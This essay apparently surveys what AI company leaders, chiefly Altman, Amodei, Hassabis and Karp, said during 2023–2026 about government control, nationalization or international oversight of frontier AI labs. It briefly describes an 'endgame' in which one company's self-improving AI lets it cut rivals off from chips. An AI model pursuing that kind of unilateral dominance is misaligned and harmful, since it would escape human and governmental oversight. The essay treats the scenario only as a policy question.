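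On March 3 Altman told employees that operational decisions belonged to the military and that they had no say in them, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). In an interview that spring he said that the world would have to answer within a year whether AI companies or governments were more powerful, and that it was very important for governments to be. TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’* also quotes him as saying that he had been "miscalibrated" about how much people mistrusted the government. Wanting governments to be more powerful than AI companies doesn't amount to supporting a takeover, because a government can be more powerful than a company that it regulates, taxes and buys from.

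Two of his colleagues joined the session on X, and their answers show how much control OpenAI thought it had kept. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" language but had made the Pentagon write the relevant laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons into the contract. OpenAI also said it could build technical limits, such as a system that checks each request and refuses those that cross the company's red lines. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had expected too much from contract language. But Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the extra terms "window dressing", and Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons at any time.

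None of them discussed whether a government should run OpenAI. Their answers partly explain what "close partnership" means. The state decides how to use the model within the law, and the company decides what the model will refuse to do. That division became less secure in September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation over what its future models might refuse to do. OpenAI has some protection because, by its account, the Pentagon agreed to its technical limits in advance.

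### From one government to many

In June 2026 OpenAI's leaders again called for international coordination, as they had in 2023. On June 1, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, not any single company or organization. Later that month, Altman and Pachocki published a plan for AGI, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work falls behind, because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete.

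According to NDTV, the plan also argued that AGI should not stay in the hands of a few companies or governments. This fits poorly with the March 1 post if the post meant an American project, which would put AGI in the hands of one government. An international project that shared its models would avoid the problem. Altman may have meant something like that, but he hasn't said so.

On July 2, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a fuller version of the proposal, which came after a G7 summit in France. Altman wrote that an international body could govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. His models were the rules for aviation safety, the standards for international finance and the IAEA, which worked even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. All three leave the regulated activity to companies or individual states, so Altman was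 proposing supervision rather than a government project. In the same week, the *Financial Times* reported that he was floating the idea of giving the US public a 5% stake in the leading AI companies, according to Moon (2026).

By August, Altman was warning on David Senra's podcast that some people were so frightened by the risks of AI that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He feared that this would leave very few people in control of AI. Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) interprets the remark as an attack on Amodei, who had called for stronger regulation, but Altman named nobody. His warning would apply equally to a secretive government project.

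### Three end states

At a staff meeting in mid-October 2026, Altman described three possible outcomes of the AI race, according to unnamed people who knew what he had said. The technology news site The Information published their account on October 19 in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*. The article calls the outcomes proposals that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. Other outlets have repeated the story with small differences.

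| End state | Who builds the most capable AI | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| An international inspectorate like the IAEA | Separate labs | Cooperate in a body that audits models before release and tracks computing power |
| The "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | One organization that merges the main labs or oversees their work | Take part as member countries and receive models |
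| The "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky | One company whose AI improves itself | Nothing that the reports describe |

Altman reportedly preferred the inspectorate, which he had already proposed in 2023. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he favored it as the most balanced approach, but Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência* reports only that he seemed to support it.

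The Demis plan is modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund and govern. The AI version would be an international government project, much like the one in the 2023 text, if the states also directed it, but closer to a merger if the labs ran it and the states only received the models. Whether the plan counts as a government takeover depends on who would run it, which the reports don't make clear.

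In the third outcome, one company gets so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else’s GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. The image comes from Yudkowsky, who has used destroying the world's GPUs as an example of a drastic step that might stop others from building dangerous AI. In Altman's version, the company has enough economic power to cut its competitors off from chips. "Obviously I think that one’s terrible," he said, adding that he had included it for completeness. A source quoted by Inc. Russia said that some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, a competitor.

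Altman did not include an American government project among the three outcomes he listed for his staff, unless he counted it under the Demis plan. Seven months earlier, he had written that a government project might be better. Perhaps he had come to regard a national project as unrealistic, or had always preferred an international one. He may also have left it out because he was listing ideas from within the industry, where few people want Washington to take over their companies. The reports don't quote him fully enough to tell.

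Some of the coverage also presented the list as a prediction. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), for example, has a headline about Altman's warning that a single company could end up with all the power. None of the accounts gives a probability for any of the outcomes. They all report that OpenAI intends to decide which path to support within a year, which would be by about October 2027.

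In November, Altman and Brockman both strongly disagreed with gradually handing control from people to AI systems. Altman said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, and he asked companies to cooperate on shared safety standards, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The reported remarks did not mention a government project.

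### Does OpenAI act as if it wanted a government project?

OpenAI has accepted a good deal of government influence. In the summer of 2026 it first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, after the Trump administration pressed it to stagger the release. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and OpenAI said the government gave it a green light before the public release on July 9. The company also changed its plans during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). It later let the government review GPT-6 Astra before release.

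All this fits the "close partnership" of March 1, and it slowed OpenAI somewhat and limited its freedom. But OpenAI still decided what to train, and it had good commercial reasons to cooperate. The government had just used export restrictions to force Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. OpenAI would probably have cooperated even if Altman had not wanted a government project.

OpenAI's critics point to its political work. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026) covers their reaction to policy ideas that Altman had compared to the New Deal. One complaint concerned Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman has supported with his own money. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores when he ran for Congress. Bores was the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group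 Encode accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken a similar California bill, SB 53, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to go after critics.

If the accusations are right, they are awkward for Altman, who thinks the state should perhaps build AGI itself. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is far less than a government project would impose. OpenAI usually answers that it wants one federal standard instead of many different state laws, which would explain opposition to a state bill, but not intimidation. Brockman's donations are his own, and he has never said in public that he shares Altman's preference.

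Altman has given several reasons for building AGI in a private company anyway. He thinks a government project is unlikely, so OpenAI has to plan for a world without one. He and his co-authors argued in 2023 that nobody could reliably stop superintelligence, which implies that others would keep building it if OpenAI stopped. In October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, he complained to staff that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI and hardly any workable ones, and said OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. He also said he had rushed the Pentagon deal to calm the conflict between the military and the industry, and that a good relationship between them was critical for the next couple of years.

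Given these reasons, Altman can consistently believe that a government project would be better and still develop AGI privately while no government is starting one. But he is unusually well placed to push for such a project. He talks to cabinet secretaries, and OpenAI has published detailed proposals on infrastructure, standards and an international inspectorate. In the statements described here, he never asked Congress or the president to set up a government project, and he never offered to put OpenAI into one. He has also worked to make private development succeed by raising very large sums from private investors and, according to Inc. Russia's account, preparing to sell shares to the public.

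A public share sale would make the preference harder to act on. New shareholders would be paying for OpenAI's future profits, and a government project would either take those profits away or require the state to buy the shareholders out. OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the company, so it could still argue that its mission comes first, but Altman has not said whether he would ask it to make that argument.

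## What have Anthropic's leaders said about a government takeover?

Dario Amodei has said that the US government should not take over Anthropic, a more direct position than Altman's. He has also said he would rather the government had been involved in AI from the start, and that he is scared of both companies and governments having the technology. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and interviewers have been asking him since 2023 who should control very capable AI.

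### "Some politically legitimate process"

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei who would control superhuman models in five years if nobody had misused them. Amodei expected "substantial involvement of some kind of government or assembly of government bodies". But he thought it would be naive to hand a model to the United Nations or to "whoever happens to be in office at a given time". He wanted a politically legitimate process that involved the people building the technology, elected authorities and everyone the technology would affect.

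Amodei's answer mixes a forecast (governments would be involved) with a preference (there needed to be a legitimate process). Patel's question gave the forecast a deadline of 2028, which most statements of this kind lack, but "substantial involvement" is so broad that someone could argue the voluntary review of models in 2026 already counts.

Patel asked what the controlling body would look like. Amodei said it was hard to know in advance, and suggested trying out arrangements on less powerful models first. Patel then asked whether AGI built by Anthropic would be controlled by the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was to gain the power to appoint most of the company's board. Amodei replied that running Anthropic was different from making decisions about AGI on behalf of humanity, and that those decisions should not necessarily be made by Anthropic or any other single entity.

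Amodei gave two possible solutions. Anthropic could open the trust to many people from around the world, or the trust could keep its narrow role while "some broad committee somewhere" managed the AGIs of all the companies. If governments appointed that committee, the arrangement would be close to an international government project, because the companies would no longer decide how their models were used. But Amodei followed the idea with "I don't know" and warned against utopian plans, so he was not proposing it.

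Amodei was firmer about slowing down. When Patel asked what Anthropic would do once a training run cost $10 billion, he said that serious danger might lead companies or governments to limit how fast models are scaled up, and that Anthropic supported such limits. He later said that unsolved safety problems could justify "a certain amount of centralized control from the government until we've solved these problems". Once they were solved, he wanted people to decide for themselves how to live with AI, through markets and democracy. He did not say who would judge that the problems were solved, or what would make a government give up control.

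Patel also asked when Anthropic would be "Los Alamos-ing it", a reference to the secret site where the US government designed the atomic bomb. Amodei recalled a running joke that AGI would come from a data center next to a nuclear power plant next to a bunker. He thought something like this might happen if progress was as fast as he expected, though perhaps nothing "quite as cartoonish". He admitted that Anthropic's security could not yet stop a very determined state. Weak security at the labs is a common argument for a takeover, but Amodei didn't say who would own or guard the bunker.

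### Laws for the near term, "governance" for the long term

On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with the heads of a few companies, himself included, making the decisions about AI's future. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Amodei wanted heavier regulation. Such regulation would leave the companies in private hands.

When he spoke to Patel again in early 2026, he worried that the most consequential decision of the period might come when somebody walked into his office with half a page of notes and gave him two minutes to choose between A and B. In his example, he picks B because he has to eat lunch. This is a reason to have somebody else review such decisions, but it isn't an argument for state ownership, because an official running a government project could be just as rushed.

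The second conversation, published as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, followed Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which he wrote for an audience that included policymakers and national security officials. He told Patel that in the essay he had doubted whether AI companies could keep each other in check, because three or four of them were building models "derived from the same thing". A single model or person might also be able to do damage that nobody else could prevent. In the long run, he said, the world would need "some architecture of governance" for a very large number of people, AI systems and companies that combine the two. It would have to preserve civil liberties and probably also monitor for dangers such as engineered pathogens, and governments might have to build it together.

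His plans for the near term were much more modest:

- **Transparency first.** Companies would have to disclose information that helps outsiders monitor the risks of bioterrorism and of AI acting on its own.
- **Targeted rules once there is evidence.** If AI-assisted bioterrorism turned out to be a serious threat, a law could force companies to use classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei thought this might be necessary before the end of 2026.
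- **One federal standard.** He opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because its supporters had no federal rules to put in their place. He would accept a federal law that set a standard and stopped states from deviating from it.

Amodei was wary of giving politicians a say in what the models value. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of principles it calls a constitution. He described a "crazy idea" in which representative governments would require every company's constitution to open with the same section, which would override the rest. This would give the state influence over how models are trained, not just how they are tested or sold. He said he wouldn't do it because it was too rigid and legislatures were too slow, but he didn't rule out a much lighter version.

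Amodei also expected one country or coalition to gain a large military advantage from AI at some point, and he wanted democracies to have more bargaining power when countries then negotiated the rules. He said he was not advocating that the countries in the lead just announce "Okay, we're in charge now", and that taking complete control would be wrong. He differs in this from supporters of a national project that would use AI to control everyone else's AI development, although he shares their wish for the US to stay ahead of China.

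In the same interview, he estimated a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his equivalent of AGI, would exist within ten years. He gave no probability that a government would take charge of it.

### "Not tenable" for a company to decide

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Soon afterward, on February 27, Amodei told CBS News that it was not tenable in the long term for a private company to decide how the military may use AI, and that Congress had to set the limits (Ma, 2026). He said he accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted, but not domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026).

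Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked why Anthropic, a private company, should have more say over military AI than the Pentagon. According to a transcript from Versolexis, Amodei began by saying that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the field had run into either limit. That addressed the limits' practical effects, but Kent had asked about authority, and Anthropic could lack the right to impose a limit even if it never got in anyone's way. Amodei's remark about Congress answers her better, because in it he concedes that Anthropic should not hold this power permanently.

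Amodei also told CBS that Anthropic supplied its models for the sake of national security, not for any particular administration or group of officials. In his first interview after the designation, with *The Economist*, he apologized for how he had handled the crisis but said that Anthropic would still sue, to avoid a "chilling" effect on its business (*An interview with Dario Amodei*, 2026). Anthropic asked the courts to settle the part of the dispute that existing law covered and wanted Congress to settle the rest.

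### "Why wouldn't the government take you over?"

Amodei gave his fullest answer about a takeover in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. The interview took place on April 30, 2026, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, before the government restricted exports of Anthropic's models. Bloomberg released the 47-minute program *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) on June 10 and a longer version of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a week later.

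Chang asked why the government wouldn't take Anthropic over, and why it would let a private company control something so powerful. Amodei called this a very serious question and said he shared the concern behind it. Then he said, "I don't think the government should outright take us over", according to the transcription service Cockatoo.

He then argued that the state had built, or at least started, every earlier powerful technology. The government built nuclear weapons and kept control of them. Research in federal laboratories and universities led to the internet, GPS and cell phones. He said AI was the first such technology to come from the private sector, and that the government had arrived late and had no serious role. He called this "a dangerous and unstable situation" and said he would not have chosen it.

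In the longer version, he explained why he was building AI in a company anyway. He said somebody was going to build it, because the technology was possible and valuable and America's adversaries were working on it. He thought the problem was that the government had not done it, and he did not blame the private sector for stepping in.

He proposed checks on both companies and the government, and said each should also act as a check on the other. "I'm scared of companies having it, but I'm also scared of government having it," he said. For companies, he pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove most of Anthropic's directors, so it could in effect fire him. He called it a small element of public governance because it made him accountable to people who did not just own stock, and he encouraged other labs to set up something similar. For the government, he wanted Congress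 and the courts to assert themselves, and mentioned efforts in Congress to write Anthropic's red lines into law. He also said the law should require models to be tested and audited before release.

Finally, without naming anyone, he attacked people in Silicon Valley who had said that even transparency rules and export controls would destroy the industry, then began talking about nationalization as soon as they saw a real danger. He called the idea that the government should "grab it all" completely communist. He wanted safeguards to grow steadily with the power of the technology, and thought that people who swung between extremes had been caught by surprise.

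The June 10 program showed him calling private AI development dangerous but left out his explanation of why companies, including his own, were building AI, and his comments on the trust, Congress and the courts.

### How good is the argument?

Chang asked why the government would not take over, but Amodei mostly addressed whether it should. The closest he came to a forecast was the word "unstable", which suggests that the present arrangement won't last but doesn't indicate what will replace it. He gave no probability of a takeover, though in the same interview he reaffirmed his estimate of a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse.

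Amodei oversimplifies the history. AT&T's Bell Labs and Motorola did most of the work on cell phones, and the government's main contribution was to allocate the radio spectrum. The Wright brothers built their airplane with their own money, and private inventors and companies developed electric lighting and the car. American defense and science agencies, meanwhile, funded academic AI research for decades. Amodei is right about the most expensive recent stage of AI development, in which companies have paid for the largest models and decided what to do with them.

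Even where his examples hold, they don't show who should run a technology once it exists. The government started the internet and then let private companies run most of it. It still operates the GPS satellites, but private companies build many of the products that use them. Of his four examples, only nuclear weapons stayed entirely under state control. People could use his argument to support the takeover he opposes if they think AI resembles nuclear weapons, or to support public research money if they think it resembles the internet.

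His better argument is that if the government owned Anthropic, the same institution would build the model, use it, and judge whether that use was proper. A private lab can act as a check by refusing, going to court and complaining in public, as Anthropic did. But this check is weak while labs compete, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead.

The trust is a weaker check than Amodei made it sound. Voters did not choose its members, and by Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can overrule them. In 2023 Amodei had described it as a narrow body that makes decisions for Anthropic, which seems more accurate than calling it public governance.

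Amodei's view is fairly close to Altman's. Altman thought that a government project might be better, and Amodei implied that he would have preferred the state to take the lead at the beginning. Unlike Altman, Amodei then said what should happen to his own company.

Chang also asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Amodei said he identified more with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and called Oppenheimer a failure case. He was objecting to larger-than-life figures who try to be at the center of everything, not to government projects. His objection applies to the head of a private lab too.

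### Jack Clark on the role of states

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies, and that they should build up their own expertise and make AI development a shared effort. Building up expertise could mean anything from hiring people who know how to test models to building models themselves.

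In March 2025 Clark and Tyler Cowen discussed AI and national sovereignty, and how Britain and Singapore might become AI hubs (*Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, 2025). Countries like these have fewer options than the United States. Singapore has no frontier lab to take over, and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American company.

### Which degrees of control Amodei accepts

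Amodei supports a good deal of government control over what labs release, but he opposes state ownership.

| Degree of control | Amodei's position | What he has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Accepts it | Widened access to the Mythos model more slowly because US officials were worried about foreign spies |
| Power to block | Wants it | Supported government limits on scaling in 2023, and asked for a power to block releases in June 2026 |
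| Compelled terms | Depends on the terms | Wants mandatory testing, but refused to drop two limits on military use |
| State shareholding | No clear position | Did not discuss it in these interviews |
| State direction, private staff | Unclear | Accepted some temporary central control in 2023, and said in 2026 that companies should also check the government |
| Full ownership | Opposes it | Told Bloomberg that the government should not "outright" take Anthropic over |

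If the government directed Anthropic's training without taking ownership of the company, Amodei could say that this was not an "outright" takeover. But he wants companies and governments to check each other, which suggests that he would oppose it anyway, because a lab that takes orders about training can't do much to check the government.

The regulation he asks for has become stricter since 2023. In early 2026 he still wanted to start with transparency rules, but by April 30 he wanted mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that he now wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases. In a Bloomberg program released the same day, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed his thinking about testing. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and some companies that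 tried it early asked Anthropic not to release it.

Amodei has also accepted informal government influence in practice. Customers and foreign governments were asking for Mythos while American officials wanted Anthropic to slow down. Amodei called the officials' concern sensible and said both sides had valid points. Anthropic followed the officials' advice without a legal order, although it was suing the same government at the time.

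### Does refusing the Pentagon fit with wanting public authority?

Amodei says that company heads should not make the big decisions about AI, yet in February 2026 he refused terms set by a defense secretary who answers to an elected president. The Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses", meaning any use that Congress and the courts already permit. By refusing, Anthropic put its own judgment above current law on two subjects. Critics could fairly ask why Anthropic alone should be exempt from public authority.

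The company's reply is partly that it restricts types of use, not particular operations. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic won't withhold its technology from a military operation even if it privately thinks the operation is a bad idea. "You have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers," he said, according to Cockatoo's transcript. When Chang asked about reports that the military was using Claude to help choose targets in the Iran war, Amodei said this didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. But whether to use autonomous weapons is also a question of military policy, and a larger one than whether to strike a particular target, so Anthropic left operations to the military but kept two policy questions for itself.

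A company can favor strong regulation and still refuse to sell its products for certain purposes. Pfizer sells medicines that need government approval, and since 2016 it has tried to keep its drugs from being used in executions, which are legal in much of the United States. Few people would say that this contradicts support for drug regulation, since a ban on some sales doesn't oblige a company to make all the others. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon may come to depend on a few AI models, and national defense gives the state a stronger claim on a supplier than executions do.

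Amodei has also consistently taken public authority to mean a process that includes legislatures and, more recently, courts, not simply obedience to the president. In 2023, more than two years before the dispute, he told Patel that nobody should hand a model to whoever happens to be in office. On that view, he could refuse Hegseth and still accept a law from Congress.

Shortly before the dispute, Amodei told Patel that the legislative process was normally not nimble, and called a proposed Tennessee law on chatbots "dumb". If Congress takes years to write rules on AI surveillance, somebody else has to decide in the meantime. Anthropic says each supplier may set its own limits, while the Pentagon says current law is enough. Anthropic reasonably points out that surveillance law predates AI, but almost any company could say the same about almost any new technology, so that argument would be a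 poor general rule for dealing with an elected government.

Whoever runs the executive branch would probably control or appoint the agency that uses the blocking power Amodei wants. Judge Lin found that the administration punished Anthropic for public criticism, and such an administration might also block the company's models for bad reasons. Amodei's remedy is oversight by Congress and the courts, but that can be slow. Anthropic was still fighting one of the designations in November, nine months after Hegseth announced them.

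Other critics think Anthropic wants government authority over AI because it expects to benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. It also quotes another critic, who had heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". That critic inferred a vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI.

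The quotation is second-hand, and it contradicts what Amodei has said in public. In 2023 he said that even if Anthropic built AGI, it didn't follow that Anthropic should decide about it for humanity. In July 2025, on the *Big Technology* podcast, he angrily denied wanting to control the industry and called the accusation an "outrageous lie" (Fortune, 2025). Still, the critic's description fits the early months of Mythos quite well, because Anthropic chose which organizations could use the model and American officials influenced how quickly it added more.

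Chang also asked why anyone should be comfortable with Anthropic deciding who got access. The answer in the program was that Anthropic chose organizations with a specific worry about cyberattacks in mind, not to distribute power, and that it might not draw the line perfectly. Amodei added that the company had lost a great deal of business by withholding Mythos and that he wanted to release it more widely once the safeguards were good enough. These are sensible reasons for a temporary restriction, but a private company still made the decision, an arrangement that Amodei says makes him uncomfortable.

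In these interviews, Amodei asked Congress to write the two limits into law, but he did not say what Anthropic would do if Congress instead passed a law explicitly allowing the military to use AI for the purposes Anthropic refused. If he then dropped the limits, he would be treating Congress as the final authority. If he kept them, he would be claiming a right to refuse that no public body could override, much as Altman did over mass surveillance.

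## What have the heads of other AI companies said?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, is the only leader covered here with a design for an international project. Altman called a merger of the main labs the "Demis plan" in October 2026, and Hassabis had been describing something similar since 2023. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has come closest to predicting nationalization. Most of the others have talked about regulation instead.

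### Hassabis and the CERN model

Shortly before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Hassabis said he would love to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety. He also wanted an equivalent of the IAEA, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He argued that the world had been slow to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

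A CERN for AI safety would leave the companies in charge of building AI while governments paid for research on how to control it. In early 2025 Hassabis described a larger version, in which researchers from many countries would work together on AGI itself, an inspectorate would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body like a technical United Nations would let countries decide how to use the results. In January 2026 he was still talking about a "rigorous scientific approach to the final steps to AGI" (New Savanna, 2026).

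CERN's member states set its budget and approve its research program, with one vote each, and scientists run the experiments. If an AGI laboratory worked the same way, states would control the last stage of development, the inspection of everyone else and the use of the finished system. Such an international government project would count as a takeover. Hassabis did not say in these statements who would own the models, when the "final steps" would begin, or whether Google would hand over its staff and chips.

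CERN is an awkward model for this. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, but publishing the weights of an AGI would give the system to everyone the inspectors were trying to stop. European states pooled their money for CERN because none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone, and there were no private competitors to absorb. The AI labs already have the machines, researchers and customers, so states would have to buy them out, compel them or persuade them to join.

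Hassabis doubts that governments are ready to cooperate. At the South by Southwest festival in London, he called international cooperation on AI necessary but "difficult" in the current geopolitical context, according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*. In the January 2026 interview, he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards. So the CERN idea is a preference, and Hassabis has given no date or probability for it.

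### From an international laboratory to an American standards body

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan that governments could start on without a global agreement. In the plan, which does not mention CERN, he proposes that the United States create a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

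The plan would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class". Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
2. Labs voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. It works with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception.
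3. Once the tests have proved reliable, labs have to pass them before they can release a frontier model in the US market, even if they built it abroad.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Hassabis's proposal would start with voluntary review and later give the reviewing body the power to block releases. He does not say whether a lab could refuse to join a slowdown. If labs could not refuse, the body would also have some power over training, but it still would not choose what the labs built.

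Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal with Amodei's, which calls for a federal agency that could block a model from its first day. Hassabis would leave more of the work to an industry-funded body. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee this body, and notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. That authority was written for the securities business, so Congress would probably have to extend it before anyone could make the AI tests compulsory.

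Three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive during a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He also promised that people would keep overseeing AI that helps build better AI, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. These remarks are about Google's own conduct and don't indicate what he thinks of a CERN for AGI.

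In October 2026, after a series of hacks by AI agents, Hassabis said the world would eventually need an international framework. He described a certification process that could change quickly with the technology, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*.

On November 30 Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that people must always control AI. Burnham had questioned Hassabis and Amodei about their research two days earlier. Burnham wanted developers to disclose risks, independent experts to check their work, and people to be able to step in when a system goes wrong. He hoped to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Hassabis replied that human oversight and evolving safety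 standards were essential, and that he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026).

Human control is not the same as government control. A company whose own engineers could always switch off its models would satisfy Burnham's central principle without giving any government a say. Burnham added that elected governments should shape AI's future, but he listed nothing that would have them build it. Hassabis used to want states to run the last stage of AGI development, and now backs rules for companies that run it themselves. He may still prefer the CERN model but think only the rules are achievable.

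### Karp's warning about nationalization

Karp's company sells data and AI software to the US military and other government customers. It doesn't train frontier models, so it wouldn't be an obvious target if the government took over the labs. In early March 2026, days after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic and the United States went to war with Iran, Karp spoke at a conference in Washington run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that if Silicon Valley planned to take away everyone's white-collar job and also "screw the military", the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He used a slur for anyone who didn't see this coming, according to Fortune (2026).

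Karp claims that the government will nationalize AI companies if they displace white-collar workers and refuse to help the military. In the rest of the talk, transcribed in The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), he argued that highly educated office workers mostly vote for Democrats, so a company that eliminates their jobs makes enemies on the left. If it also withholds technology from soldiers, it makes enemies on the right. Karp told executives to imagine explaining to Republican leaders why they earn $100 million while a soldier from Iowa lacks the best equipment, and then telling progressive Democrats that their voters will be out of work.

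He called the result a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the state should nationalize the industry. Politicians would then notice that nationalization wins votes on both sides. He saw the campaign for wealth taxes as an early sign of this. In his view, hurting the rich was enough to make such taxes popular, even though they wouldn't help the poor.

Karp meant the statement as a warning, because he wanted to prevent this outcome. He also made a proposal modeled on Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios introduced because they expected Washington to rate films badly. AI companies would agree among themselves on what to do for displaced office workers, and would start from the presumption that soldiers should get whatever helps them come home safely. He thought most people in both parties also wanted to protect Americans from surveillance, and that the two sides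 in the military dispute could get close to a deal if they understood each other better.

The podcast's host introduced the talk as a warning that nationalization becomes the obvious move if AI companies don't "make common cause with the defense establishment". This leaves out the other half of Karp's condition, which is job losses. Karp's argument implies that a Pentagon contract wouldn't be enough to protect a lab, because mass unemployment would still turn much of the left against it.

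By June, Karp was talking more about jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock, which would make the public half-owner of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Karp told CNBC that within two years progressives would ask Sanders why he wanted only 50%. He also said he had spent six months warning AI executives in private, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*. The same week, he said on the technology show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs (Fortune, 2026). He said executives who boast about replacing staff with AI might as well sign up for Sanders's manifesto, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts* (Fore, 2026).

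In the words The Next Web quotes from the CNBC interview, Karp put a date on a change in progressive opinion, which could come long before any law. The Next Web presents the interview as a prediction of full nationalization within two years, which goes further than those quotes. Still, his statement is closer to a forecast than what he said in March, and people can check it in June 2028.

### Does Karp's argument hold?

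Events since March support the political part of it. By June, a socialist senator and a Republican president were both talking about public stakes in the leading labs. But the right is divided. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned conservatives that the next Democratic administration would use any new powers over AI against them.

Karp's next inference, from shared anger to nationalization, is much weaker. People who worry about jobs mainly want money or protection for workers, and a state-owned AI model would replace just as many workers as a private one. Sanders proposes a share of the stock, and Trump calls his own idea a "partnership with the American public". Both are forms of state shareholding, and a government could collect the dividends while leaving the managers in charge.

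When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. As long as one capable lab is willing to sell, the government doesn't need to own the one that refuses. Karp spoke of Silicon Valley as a whole, so his condition might require all the leading labs to refuse together. OpenAI's contract had already made a joint refusal unlikely when he gave the talk.

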